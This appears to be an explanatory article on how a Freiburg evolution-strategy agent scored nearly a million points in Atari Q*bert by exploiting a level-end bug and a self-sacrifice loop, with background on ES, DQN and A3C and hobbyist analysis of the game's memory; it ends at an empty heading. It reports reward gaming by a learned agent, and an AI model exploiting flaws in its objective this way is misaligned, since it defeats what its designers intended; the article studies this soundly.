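# The Q*bert scoring bug found by evolution strategies in 2018, and whether DQN and A3C missed it

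## What happened in Q*bert in 2018, and what does a reader need to know first?

Early in 2018, a neural network at the University of Freiburg scored close to one million points in Q*bert, a video game from the early 1980s, by exploiting a bug at the end of the first level. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported the result in *Back to Basics*, a preprint released that February and presented in July at IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence. They found the bug while testing whether an evolution strategy (ES) from the 1970s could compete with a newer and more elaborate one. An ES makes random changes to a network and moves towards the changes that score well. They tested it on eight games for the Atari 2600 home console: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Q*bert, one network finished the first level, but the game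 didn't move on to the next. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the game awarded points rapidly until it reached the study's time limit. Another solution used a smaller trick, in which the player earns points by repeatedly jumping to its death so that an enemy follows.

### The game on the Atari 2600

Gottlieb, an American maker of arcade machines, released the original Q*bert in 1982. The Freiburg networks played the version that the toy and game company Parker Brothers published for the Atari 2600 in 1983, which is a separate program for a console with 128 bytes of working memory. Arcade History, an online catalogue of games, lists three enemies of the arcade machine (Ugg, Wrong Way and Slick) as missing from this port, so it is closer to a reduced version of the original than to the updated one that BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* described.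 Warren Davis, who programmed the arcade game, told BBC News that the bug's behaviour did not look right to him and that he doubted the arcade version would show it, though he did not know the port's code.

The rules come from Parker Brothers' instruction booklet, *Q-bert* (1983). The player steers Q*bert, who hops diagonally from cube to cube on a pyramid. Each landing changes a cube's colour, and the aim is to turn every cube to a destination colour. When the last cube has turned, the round ends and a new pyramid appears. Each level has four rounds, and the fifth and final level repeats. In Level 1, one hop finishes a cube for good. Level 2 requires two hops per cube, and from Level 3 onwards, landing on a finished cube changes it from the destination colour.

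The Freiburg paper uses "level" and "round" more loosely than the booklet does. Its "first level" is evidently the first pyramid, which the booklet calls Level 1, Round 1, since the game fails to advance to the second round afterward. The bug therefore occurs at the end of the first and easiest pyramid.

A player starts with four lives and loses one by hopping off the edge of the pyramid or colliding with a red ball, a purple ball or Coily, a snake that hatches from the purple ball and chases Q*bert. (The Freiburg paper describes Coily as a purple spring, which is roughly how he looks on the Atari.) Flying discs hover beside the pyramid. If Q*bert hops onto one just as Coily closes in, the disc carries him back to the top while Coily jumps off the pyramid. The self-sacrifice trick also gets rid of the snake, although Parker Brothers describes the disc as the only way. Two green characters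 are harmless to touch: Sam, who changes the cubes back, and a ball that briefly freezes everyone else.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Changing a cube to the destination colour | 25 |
| Catching the green ball | 100 |
| Catching Sam | 300 |
| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 |
| Completing a round | 3,100 |

Completing a round is thus worth as many points as 124 cubes, which gives players a strong incentive to finish pyramids. They also earn extra lives this way, one after the first five rounds and one for every four rounds after that, according to the booklet. A score of a million points is strange by these figures, because a player who relied on round bonuses alone would have to complete more than 300 pyramids, and the game's five levels contain twenty.

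### Score as reward

The Freiburg researchers ran the game in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) through OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that packages games and other tasks for machine learning. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built the ALE on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari 2600 on a modern computer (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The conference version of *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter) reports that the level-end bug has since appeared on an original console too, so Stella did not cause it.

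The ALE sends a learning program a screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and receives a joystick action in return. Six actions are enough for this game, according to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Qbert*: do nothing, press the button, or push the stick in one of four directions. The ALE then advances the game and sends back the next image and a number called the reward, which is typically the change in score since a moment earlier.

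That number contains no information about the rules or the designers' intentions. A Q*bert player gets the same signal for 25 points from turning a cube as for 25 points from a malfunction. It is hard to see how a general platform for dozens of games could add a term for playing as intended.

Researchers knew about the consequences well before 2018. Bellemare and colleagues gave the ALE an optional limit on the length of a game partly because a player can make Tennis go on forever by refusing to serve. In their first experiments, doing nothing was the best policy in Tennis and two other games because it avoided losing points. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can maximize its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human would consider the point of the game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013)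 mention in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an earlier evolutionary method, HyperNEAT, had produced strategies that exploited flaws in several Atari games after repeated training on identical sequences.

### Policies, episodes and two kinds of run

A policy is the rule a player uses to turn what it observes into an action. In the Freiburg study, the policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called weights. Before the network receives the screen image, software shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, removes the colour, and stacks the four most recent images so that movement is visible. The network then computes one number for each joystick action, and the player performs the action with the highest number.

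A frame is a single screen image, and the Atari produces 60 of them per second. Players in these experiments normally hold each action for four frames, so they make 15 choices per second. Each choice is called a decision step. An episode is one game, from the reset until the player loses the last life or reaches a limit the researchers set. At Freiburg the limit was 25,000 decision steps, or about 28 minutes of play at the console's normal speed.

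Researchers differ on where a training episode should end. The best-known DQN experiments, from 2015, ended it whenever the player lost a life, as Machado and colleagues point out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues continued it through all the lives because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives, and the self-sacrifice trick is one of these.

The word "run" has two meanings in this literature. A training run begins with random weights and ends, after many thousands of games, with one finished policy. The Freiburg group carried out three training runs for each game and method, each using 400 processors for ten hours. An evaluation run is a single game that a finished policy plays with its weights frozen, to measure its score. Each finished policy had thirty evaluation runs.

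The original ALE is fully deterministic, so a frozen policy would play the same game every time from the same starting point. To prevent this, the researchers began each game with a random number of idle steps, up to thirty, which shifts the timing of everything that follows. A policy that depends on exact timing can do very well after one delay and badly after another, which is why the policy was tested over thirty games even though it no longer changed.

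The number of training runs that lead to the bug therefore indicates how readily the search finds it, while the number of evaluation runs that trigger it indicates how reliably one policy does so. If the same policy triggered the bug in thirty evaluation runs, that would still count as one discovery.

### How DQN and A3C learn

People usually compare the Freiburg result with deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error, using rewards. The two that matter here, DQN and A3C, both came from the company DeepMind.

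The older one is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in 2013 with seven Atari games, Q*bert among them. A DQN does not output a plan. For each possible action it predicts the total future reward that would follow, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones, and the player usually takes the action with the highest prediction. During training it sometimes takes a random action instead, so that it also gathers experience of moves that look poor. After each action the program stores what happened: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. It then draws a random batch of these records from memory and corrects the network's predictions. The target for each prediction is

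r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount on the future (a number between 0 and 1), and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's own best prediction for the next situation.

Suppose the network predicts 3.0 for a hop to the left, the hop earns a reward of 1, the best prediction from the new cube is 2.5, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5, so the program raises the prediction slightly. In this scheme, reward spreads backwards through the game one step at a time. The 2013 program also replaced every positive reward with 1 during training, so that the same settings would work for many games. Luring Coily to his death, worth 500 points, therefore counted for no more than colouring one cube.

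The second algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic or A3C, adjusts the policy directly. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network two outputs: a probability for each action, and an estimate of how much reward to expect from the current situation. Many copies of the game run side by side, each with its own player, and all of them contribute changes to one shared set of weights. After every few actions, or at the end of an episode, the program compares what happened with what the network had expected. The difference is the advantage:

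A = (discounted rewards from the last few actions) + (discounted value of the situation reached) − (value of the situation at the start)

The program makes the actions just taken more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. An extra term in the calculation favors keeping the policy's probabilities spread out, which makes the policy less likely to settle too early on one way of playing.

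DQN learns from single actions, and A3C from short stretches of them, while the game is still going on. An evolution strategy instead plays a complete game with each altered copy of the network and uses only the final score, with no record of which hop earned which points. If a copy finishes with nearly a million points, that single score puts it at the top of the ranking. DQN or A3C would learn from the same points through a long series of small corrections, and only if its player had already reached the place where the bug occurs.

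### The questions the case raises

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with their own reconstruction of one from the company OpenAI. They ran neither DQN nor A3C, so their Freiburg experiments do not establish that evolution found something deep reinforcement learning could not. Any statement about DQN or A3C has to rest on scores that other groups published, from players that trained for different lengths of time and under different rules.

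Two factual questions remain. How many of the Freiburg runs, of either kind, found the bug? And why do the published scores of DQN and A3C show no sign of it? The bug may have been hard to trigger even for a player in the right place, or DQN and A3C may rarely have come near the situation in which it appears. The final scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since both would produce ordinary scores.

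## How does the evolution strategy train a player?

At any moment, canonical ES holds one set of network weights, written θ. Chrabaszcz and colleagues set out in seven lines of pseudocode how the program changes them. One round of the procedure, a generation, runs like this:

1. Make 798 copies of the current weights and add fresh random noise to every weight in every copy.
2. Play one game with each copy and record the final score.
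3. Sort the copies by score, best first.
4. Keep the best 50 and drop the other 748.
5. Take a weighted average of the 50, in which better copies count for more. This average becomes the new set of current weights.

The program starts from random weights and repeats the loop until its time runs out.

In symbols, copy number i has the weights θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of 1.7 million random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the step size, which sets how strong the noise is. After sorting, ε₁ belongs to the best copy, ε₂ to the second best, and so on. The update is

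θ(new) = θ(old) + σ · (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where the w's are the recombination weights, fixed numbers that say how much each place in the ranking counts. They add up to 1, so the formula gives the same result as averaging the 50 copies directly. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on a more elaborate relative of this method, presents the update in both forms and describes unequal weights as a kind of selection in their own right, on top of the cut at 50.

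### The recombination weights

With μ standing for the number of copies kept, the weight for place i is

wᵢ = (log(μ + 0.5) − log i) / S

where S is the sum of log(μ + 0.5) − log j over all places j from 1 to μ. Dividing by S only makes the weights add up to 1. For μ = 50, the top of the fraction is log 50.5 − log 1 = 3.92 for the best copy and log 50.5 − log 50 = 0.01 for the fiftieth. S comes to 47.62.

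| Place in the ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 3.4% |
| 25 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.02% |
| 51 to 798 | 0 |

The ten best copies together supply about half of the average. *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation* (2008) uses the same formula and notes that the top fifth of the weights always adds up to about half the total. It also gives a way to calculate how many equal weights a set of unequal ones is equivalent to. Here that number is about 27, so the program averages out random noise about as well as if it had kept 27 copies and weighted them equally.

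*Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019) traces the logarithmic weights to an analysis of how much progress a step should make on average when the noise is equally strong in every direction, as it was in the Freiburg experiments. These weights are still the default in the software package that *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes.

The algorithm's basic loop dates from the 1970s, but the parts added to it are newer. Chrabaszcz and colleagues credit the basic strategy to Ingo Rechenberg's 1973 work, cite a 1997 source for the weighted average, and use two techniques from OpenAI's 2017 work.

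### What a very high score is worth

The update uses scores only to rank the copies. The top copy gets a weight of 8.2% and the runner-up gets 6.8%, whether they are one point or 990,000 points apart. If copies were weighted by their raw scores instead, one copy with a million points would outweigh 797 copies with 1,000 points each put together.

The program discards all 798 copies after each update, including the best one. The new weights lie only 8.2% of the way from the old weights to the best copy's, and they also include noise from 49 other copies. Even if the best copy scored a million points, the updated network may be unable to do the same.

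The discovery lasts only if some of the next 798 copies repeat it. If three do, they take the first three places, with a combined weight of about 21% of the update, and the new network weights shift towards whatever the three have in common. That should make the behaviour more frequent in the following generation, and once ten copies show it, they account for half of the update. If no copy repeats it, only the small shift from the first time remains, and later generations can easily undo that.

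Luck also affects the ranking, because each copy plays only one game and the length of the idle period at the start varies. A mediocre copy with a favourable start can rank above a better one. Averaging 50 copies reduces this effect.

According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, researchers at Uber argued in 2017 that an evolution strategy optimizes the performance of all the noisy copies together rather than that of a single network. It should therefore tend to find weights that still work after small changes. If that is right, the method is unlikely to settle on an exploit that needs one exact combination of weights, however many points it brings. Tolerance to changed weights differs from tolerance to changed starting conditions, though, and at Freiburg even the best policies for some games failed when the start of the game shifted.

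### How OpenAI's version differs

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents OpenAI ES. This method also adds noise to the weights, plays the game, compares scores and adjusts the weights, but the details differ at nearly every step.

The noise comes in mirrored pairs. For each random list ε, one copy gets the weights θ + σε and another gets θ − σε. After the games, the program replaces the scores with ranks, scaled so that the worst copy has 0 and the best has just under 1. It then computes

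g = (1 / σλ) · (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_λε_λ)

where λ is the number of copies, r is a copy's rank, and ε is the noise that copy received, with a minus sign for the mirrored ones. The result g estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the average score fastest.

If one copy in a pair ranks at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.4, together they contribute 0.9ε − 0.4ε = 0.5ε, a push in the direction of ε. If both ranked at 0.9, their contributions would cancel out, as they should when the comparison gives no reason to prefer either direction. This cancellation is why mirroring makes the estimate less erratic.

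Finally, an optimizer, a standard routine from deep learning, turns g into a step by combining it with earlier gradients and setting the step's length. The program also shrinks all weights slightly each time (weight decay) so that they do not grow large relative to the noise.

Unlike OpenAI ES, canonical ES has no mirrored pairs, optimizer or weight decay. It also gives the best copies much more influence, with the top copy supplying 8.2% of the total weight in the sum. In OpenAI ES every copy counts, even the worst, and the top copy among 798 supplies less than 1%, by a rough count. A rare success might therefore affect training more strongly in canonical ES, but the Freiburg experiments did not isolate the effect of this difference.

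Both methods ignore the size of a winning margin. Salimans and colleagues chose ranks to remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre solution.

### The likeness to REINFORCE

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe OpenAI ES as equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm, the family to which A3C belongs, and compare it with REINFORCE, an early member published in 1992. Policy-gradient methods face the problem that nobody can differentiate a video game: there is no formula that says how the score would change if one weight changed a little. What the program does know is the probability with which it drew each random choice, and that probability has a simple derivative. REINFORCE relies on the identity

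gradient of E[F] = E[F · gradient of log p]

where F is the score, p is the probability of the random choice that led to it, and E is the average over many tries. The program tries random choices, multiplies each score by the derivative on the right, and averages. Choices that led to high scores become more likely.

OpenAI ES applies REINFORCE to randomly drawn weights instead of the usual randomly drawn actions. Each copy's weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ, for which the gradient of log p is ε/σ. Putting this into the identity and averaging over λ copies gives (1 / σλ) times the sum of Fε, which is the formula for g with scores in place of ranks.

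Salimans and colleagues show that when the noise is in the actions, the variance, or random error, of the gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in a game, because each action adds its own share. Noise in the weights enters once per game, so that part of the variance stays the same however long the game lasts. Policy-gradient methods usually reduce the variance by discounting later rewards, which can skew the estimate when an action has consequences much later.

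The Freiburg paper gives no such derivation for canonical ES, but the method's update, like that of OpenAI's ES, is a sum of noise lists weighted by rank. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note in their preprint that the recombination weights serve a similar purpose to OpenAI's ranks.

### The network and the training budget

The network comes from DeepMind's 2015 DQN work, with minor changes. Three layers scan the stacked screen images for local patterns, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and a final layer rates the joystick actions. The 512-unit layer holds about 1.6 million of the 1.7 million weights. The player always takes the top-rated action, so the only randomness comes from the noise in the weights and the idle steps at the start. Each copy therefore tests one altered way of playing for a whole game.

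One of the changes, virtual batch normalization, came from OpenAI. Salimans and colleagues had found that in some games, adding noise to such a network tended to produce players that took the same action whatever was on the screen, which left the search very little to select from. Virtual batch normalization solved this by rescaling the signals inside the network using a fixed sample of game screens, which makes a network with random weights respond to small differences in the image. The Freiburg team used 128 screens from random play as the sample.

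The second borrowed technique makes it practical to spread the work over hundreds of processors. Every processor stores the same large table of random numbers and uses a section of it as noise. A processor only has to send its score and a position in the table, and the others can reconstruct the copy. This avoids sending 1.7 million numbers between processors after every game, which would be slow. The GitHub user liorfuks notes in *meta_pop*, a copy of the Freiburg code, that the code builds on starter code from OpenAI.

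In each generation, one of the 400 processors tested the current unaltered weights and the other 399 each played the games of two copies, for a total of 798 copies. The paper labels the ten-hour budget "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed about that long. Its "1 hour" results come from the same training runs after two hours or one billion frames, whichever came first, to match OpenAI's budget of one billion frames per game.

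The researchers first included a routine that adjusts the step size σ during training, as is standard in such algorithms. With 1.7 million weights and at most a few thousand generations, σ hardly changed, so they dropped the routine from the published description. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a later paper by Fuks, Awad and colleagues from the same university, gives σ as 0.01. The random starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the noise is initially about a fifth the size of a typical weight.

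The number of copies to keep mattered more. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six values between 10 and 400, with three training runs for each. The best value depended on the game, but they chose 50 for all games. They mention no similar search for OpenAI ES, so canonical ES may have had a slight advantage in the comparison.

The Freiburg group also kept the limit on game length fixed throughout training. OpenAI had adjusted its limit during training, for example to twice the average game length, so that processors with short games would not wait long for the others. The Freiburg group had to rebuild OpenAI ES for Atari because no public version existed, and their version's scores differed from the published results, most of all in Q*bert. They attribute the differences mainly to the fixed limit, which favours players that do well in long games from the first generation onwards.

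Results from Fuks and colleagues suggest that the limit on game length may affect what a search can find. They trained networks on short games first and gradually lengthened the games, which raised scores by about 30% on average across nine different games after ten hours. In Space Invaders, this method lowered scores. After two hours, the games were still too short for the mothership to appear, and the networks did not learn to shoot it reliably.

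### Results on the other games

The table gives the mean scores of the three training runs for each method after "5 hours", from best to worst. OpenAI ES in the table is the Freiburg version.

| Game | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 5,879 / 5,331 / 4,581 | 4,940 / 3,843 / 2,253 |
| Beam Rider | 1,591 / 965 / 704 | 4,617 / 1,306 / 714 |
| Breakout | 106 / 80 / 13 | 26 / 19 / 14 |
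| Enduro | 87 / 77 / 69 | 115 / 80 / 58 |
| Pong | 21 / 11 / −10 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,850 / 1,203 / 947 | 1,424 / 1,040 / 960 |
| Space Invaders | 2,186 / 1,685 / 1,648 | 2,327 / 1,889 / 1,707 |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the best run of canonical ES with the best run of OpenAI's method, and did the same for the middle and worst runs. Including Q*bert, this gave 24 comparisons. Canonical ES was significantly better in 9 and significantly worse in 7, with no significant difference in the other 8. They conclude that the simple method is competitive with OpenAI's, which the results support, though they would not support a claim that it is better. The statistical test compared thirty games by one finished policy with thirty games by another, so a significant result means that those two policies differ. Three training runs per game are too few to say much about the methods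 in general, especially when runs of the same method on Pong can end with scores as different as a perfect 21 and −10.

More training helped. Canonical ES improved significantly between "1 hour" and "5 hours" in 16 of the 24 cases.

Some of the trained players found good tactics. The best Breakout player opened a hole at the side of the wall and shot the ball through it, as players trained by reinforcement learning do, but it could lose quickly from a different start. The best Space Invaders player hit every mothership. The Alien player picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and collected points for each new one, but it could not detect when the invincibility wore off. The researchers connect the Space Invaders and Alien tactics to the absence of reward clipping, which DQN uses to make large and small rewards count equally.

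Fuks and colleagues later trained canonical ES five more times on each of nine games, not including Q*bert, and saw similarly wide variation. On Alien, mean scores after ten hours ranged from 1,372 to 6,373. The researchers describe the policies as brittle. A Pong player, for example, might score well overall and still miss easy balls.

In Seaquest and Enduro, most training runs ended in much the same mediocre behaviour. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface regularly for oxygen. The trained players dived to the bottom, fired left and right, occasionally hit something, and soon ran out of air. In Enduro, a racing game, they kept to the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever they hit the car in front. These are local optima, solutions that every small change makes worse, though much better ones exist further away. Both behaviours are easy to reach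 and score far above random play, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the search has trouble leaving them.

The ranking explains why the player doesn't learn to surface in Seaquest. The submarine shoots nothing while it surfaces, and surfacing raises the score only if the player then uses the extra air. A copy that surfaces clumsily scores less than one that stays down and keeps firing, so it drops out of the top 50 and its tendency to surface is lost.

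Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the same trap with a version of OpenAI ES. The median score stuck at 960, and the player never came up for air. When they made the search ignore the score and favour networks that behaved differently from earlier ones, the player learned to surface in all five training runs, although the median score rose only to 1,044.5. Selecting for both score and novelty raised it to 2,329.7. The network was evidently capable of surfacing, but the search guided by score alone had not found that behaviour. Salimans and colleagues had avoided this trap with other settings, but Conti and colleagues saw plain ES settle too early in five of the twelve games they tested, including Q*bert.

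## What were the two exploits, and what in the game causes them?

In Q*bert, canonical ES found two ways of scoring that hardly involve colouring pyramids. With the level-end bug, a player finishes the first pyramid and then keeps collecting points on it, while the self-sacrifice loop scores points without the player ever finishing that pyramid. In the conference version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both as bugs but do not explain either. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from hobbyists who have played the cartridge for decades or studied its code.

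### What happens in the level-end bug

Chrabaszcz and colleagues report in their preprint that after completing the first pyramid, the trained agent kept hopping from cube to cube, seemingly at random, while the cubes blinked and the score climbed.

In the conference version, Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute the bug to a specific sequence of moves that completes the pyramid, and they no longer mention the random-looking hops afterwards. Players who have tried to reproduce the bug found that the moves before and after the level ends both matter.

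Many Atari enthusiasts discussed the bug on the AtariAge website and forum. In a thread that LS650 (2018) opened on 28 February, a user called Atariboy described the researchers' video. The player quickly loses three lives by jumping off the bottom row, finishes the pyramid with the last life, and then moves around on flashing cubes with no enemies in sight.

Nobody has established whether the three early deaths matter. In a second AtariAge thread, started a day later by mckafka99 (2018), the user carlsson wondered whether finishing the level on the last life disturbs something in memory. FujiSkunk, who remembered running into the bug as a player, doubted that the number of lives mattered. The deaths may be a side effect of training. Losing a life does not reduce the score, so training did not directly penalize it, and each death changes where the enemies are when the pyramid is complete.

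The clearest instructions come from gsampson35, who reproduced the bug on his own console and explained it in the second thread in April 2018. The player follows the network's pattern of moves on the first pyramid, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves. He wrote that Q*bert can then move only on the bottom two rows. A month earlier, another user, R.Cade, had tried to move after completing the level and could not.

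According to the Atari Compendium, an online reference work on Atari games, Q*bert can climb above the bottom rows if he jumps while the cube under him is blue. When players repeat the exact sequence of moves, a red Coily appears, the empty pyramid disappears and the next round begins normally. The entry attributes the difference between this outcome and the lasting glitch to a slight pause before the first jump after completing the round. It does not state explicitly which outcome needs the pause, but the instructions from gsampson35 suggest that pausing makes the glitch last.

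FujiSkunk had come across the bug by accident. He often pulled on the joystick while the game was still awarding the end-of-level bonus, to get moving before enemies appeared in the next level. Sometimes Q*bert jumped off the bottom of the old pyramid, and the next level began with a very different starting colour. FujiSkunk could never make this happen consistently, but he was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the board when the level ended, as Coily had been every time it happened to him.

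### A possible cause in the game's memory

The most detailed explanation comes from ChildOfCv, who read about the discovery in July 2020 and tried to trace the cause in a post in LS650's thread. His explanation starts from another fault in the game, which sometimes makes Coily advance two cubes at once.

According to ChildOfCv, the program keeps a number for Coily that counts down through fourteen animation states. At state 7, the program picks his next cube by comparing his position with Q*bert's. If Q*bert is to the right, the target shifts one place to the right, and otherwise one to the left. If Q*bert is lower, the target shifts down a row, and otherwise up a row. At state 0, the program places Coily on the target cube. Any number above 14 keeps him still, so the program freezes him by setting the number to 32 at the end of a level and to a high value when Q*bert catches the green ball.

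The fault appears when the freeze comes after the program picks a cube but before it moves Coily there. The number then runs down again and passes 7 a second time, and the program shifts the target another step without cancelling the first. Coily then moves two cubes instead of one. Players sometimes see this in ordinary games, usually after the pause that the green ball causes.

In the network's pattern of moves, the level ended with Q*bert in the bottom row and Coily just above him. ChildOfCv's guess is that the double move then carried Coily off the board. The port's pyramid has six rows, as Arcade History notes, so the steps would be these:

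| Event | Coily's number | Coily's row | Target row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program picks the next cube | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| The last cube turns and the freeze begins | 32 | 5 | 6 |
| The program picks again, with Q*bert still below | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| The program moves Coily | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Row 7 does not exist on this pyramid, but the program doesn't stop Coily from entering it. The effect depends on how the game stores its data. ChildOfCv found that the program keeps a list of horizontal positions for drawing the objects that come down the pyramid. The list leaves out the top row because objects always land on the second row first. The countdown for the level bonus comes right after this list, at memory address $D0 (the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number).

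If the list has one entry per row, rows 2 to 6 take up the first five entries. Row 7 would use the sixth, where the game already stores the bonus countdown. While Coily is in row 7, the program would therefore keep overwriting the countdown with his horizontal position.

If the position is stored as 75, the countdown drops to 74 and the program resets it to 75, over and over. The round cannot end because the countdown never reaches zero. Presumably the bonus phase continues all this time, which would explain the flashing cubes and the constant flow of points, although ChildOfCv does not say this explicitly.

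Some of what players noticed fits this account. FujiSkunk had written two years earlier that Coily seemed to be necessary. ChildOfCv points out that Coily can still be heard after he leaves the screen, so the program has not removed him. The sound continues because the program plays it when it picks a cube, not when it draws the move. In the comments on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018), Tempest_2084 wrote that enemies in this version teleport between cubes while Q*bert really jumps, which agrees with the claim that Coily changes position all at once when his number reaches 0.

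The pause might also be part of the explanation. For Coily to reach row 7, Q*bert must still be below him when the program picks a cube for the second time. A player who hops upwards immediately may prevent this. ChildOfCv doesn't discuss the pause, or explain why Q*bert can move during the bonus phase or why Q*bert is mostly confined to the bottom rows.

The red Coily is harder to explain. ChildOfCv argues that Coily can never leave row 7, because the program has no vertical screen position for that row and so cannot calculate which way to move him. Yet the Compendium describes a Coily who appears on the glitched pyramid just as the round ends. If Coily returned to a valid row, the program would stop overwriting the countdown and the round would end normally, which is what players see. That would require some way for him to return, which ChildOfCv's explanation lacks. Alternatively, the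 version without the pause may involve a slightly different fault.

Someone could test ChildOfCv's explanation by triggering the bug in an emulator that displays the console's memory. If he is right, the value at $D0 should keep returning to Coily's horizontal position instead of counting down to zero. He had not done this himself. He called his account "just a theory" and asked whether anyone had a saved game in which the bug was happening. His post was still the last one in the thread in September 2025, and no published confirmation seems to exist, so the explanation remains an informed guess.

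### The self-sacrifice loop

The two versions of the Freiburg paper explain the loop differently. In the February preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player first collects some points from cubes, then stops trying to complete the pyramid. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the edge, and Coily follows. The player loses a life but earns enough points for killing Coily to gain a new one, and the cycle repeats.

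By July, Chrabaszcz and colleagues had dropped this explanation. In the conference version, they write that for an unknown reason the game does not count the death, so the player can repeat the trick indefinitely. They add that this "turned out to be a known bug".

The rules support the later explanation. Under Parker Brothers' rules, players earn extra lives only by completing rounds, so the looping player, which never completes one, cannot earn a life however many points it scores. If each jump used up a life, the game would end after four jumps, which would earn 2,000 points for four Coilys.

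The researchers may have had the rules of another version in mind. According to a Parker Brothers manual for a different home version, players do earn extra lives for points, the first at 6,000 and then one for every 12,000. Even those rules would not keep the loop going, because the player would lose a life with each jump but, at 500 points per Coily, would need twelve Coilys for the first extra life and 24 for each one after that.

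The preprint's explanation nevertheless reached a wide audience. BBC News said that the program received enough points for another life each time. The researchers issued their correction more than four months after the preprint.

Atari players already knew a version of the trick. FujiSkunk described it in mckafka99's thread in March 2018, between the two versions of the paper. The player lures Coily to the top of the pyramid and jumps off to the upper right just as Coily lands on the top cube. Q*bert appears to die, Coily jumps after him, and the game doesn't count the death. FujiSkunk wrote that this worked every time. According to the Atari Compendium, which credits the same jump to Tom E. Swingle, a player can use it to score more than 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid.

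The network's jump differed slightly from the human players' jump. The Compendium lists the Freiburg trick separately because the network's player goes off to the left, apparently from the left-hand cube just below the top. Human players had already found the underlying fault, in which the player dies without losing a life if Coily follows closely enough, but the network may have found a new place to use it. None of these sources explain why the player doesn't lose a life.

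FujiSkunk knew another way of getting rid of Coily at the top of the pyramid. The player hops down to the bottom, alternating left and right, always crossing the gap that divides the pyramid roughly in half. Coily sometimes jumps off the edge instead of chasing Q*bert. This is less reliable than the jump from the top, but Q*bert never has to leave the pyramid.

Players also avoid dying by jumping through enemies. If Q*bert jumps towards Coily or a red ball just as it is about to move towards him, the two pass through each other. According to the Compendium, a player who has learned the timing finds it hard to die. Atarian7, another user in mckafka99's thread, reported getting unlimited points this way, and Tempest_2084 was surprised that the Freiburg program had not used it. The Compendium labels ten of its twelve entries for the game as bugs, most of them harmless graphical glitches.

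### Was the level-end bug new?

Journalists presented the scoring bug as new from the start. The headline of Business Insider's *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* (2018) continued "in a way no human ever has". BBC News wrote that nobody had discovered the loophole before, and that no human player was believed to have found either trick. The second claim was wrong about the self-sacrifice loop. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* and CinemaBlend's *An AI Has Discovered A Never Before Found Q-Bert Glitch* make similar claims in their titles.

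The preprint behind this coverage is more cautious. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write there that canonical ES can find novel solutions and even bugs, and that they do not know why the game fails to advance. They do not claim that nobody had seen the bug before. The description "previously unknown" appears only in the July 2018 conference version.

By then, two players had said on AtariAge that they had seen it. On 1 March, in LS650's thread, Mr SQL wrote that he had seen this mode once on real hardware and was not sure how he had triggered it. FujiSkunk gave a much fuller account in the other thread the next day. Both men had probably seen the researchers' video or read about it, and neither offered a recording or a note from the time. Memories prompted this way are weak evidence, especially when the game dates from 1983.

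FujiSkunk's account still deserves some weight because it contains details that the preprint lacks. He linked the bug to using the joystick during the bonus phase, and a few weeks later gsampson35 described a trigger that also involves moving just after the level ends. FujiSkunk also thought that Coily had to be present, which later became central to ChildOfCv's explanation. ChildOfCv may have read FujiSkunk's post, so their accounts may not be independent.

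But FujiSkunk does not claim to have found the exploit. Q*bert always died before he could use the glitch, and he did not think he had ever noticed the extra points. If his memory is right, people had occasionally triggered the level-end bug by accident before 2018 without learning how to repeat or use it. Canonical ES would then have been the first to use it to get an enormous score, as far as anyone has shown.

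Other experienced players had never seen the bug. Supergun had played the game heavily when it was current, and Tempest_2084 wrote that most players had "played the 2600 version of Q*Bert to death" without seeing anything similar. Their experience suggests that the bug is rare in ordinary play, as FujiSkunk's account also implies, but it doesn't rule out that someone had triggered it before.

### Was the emulator at fault?

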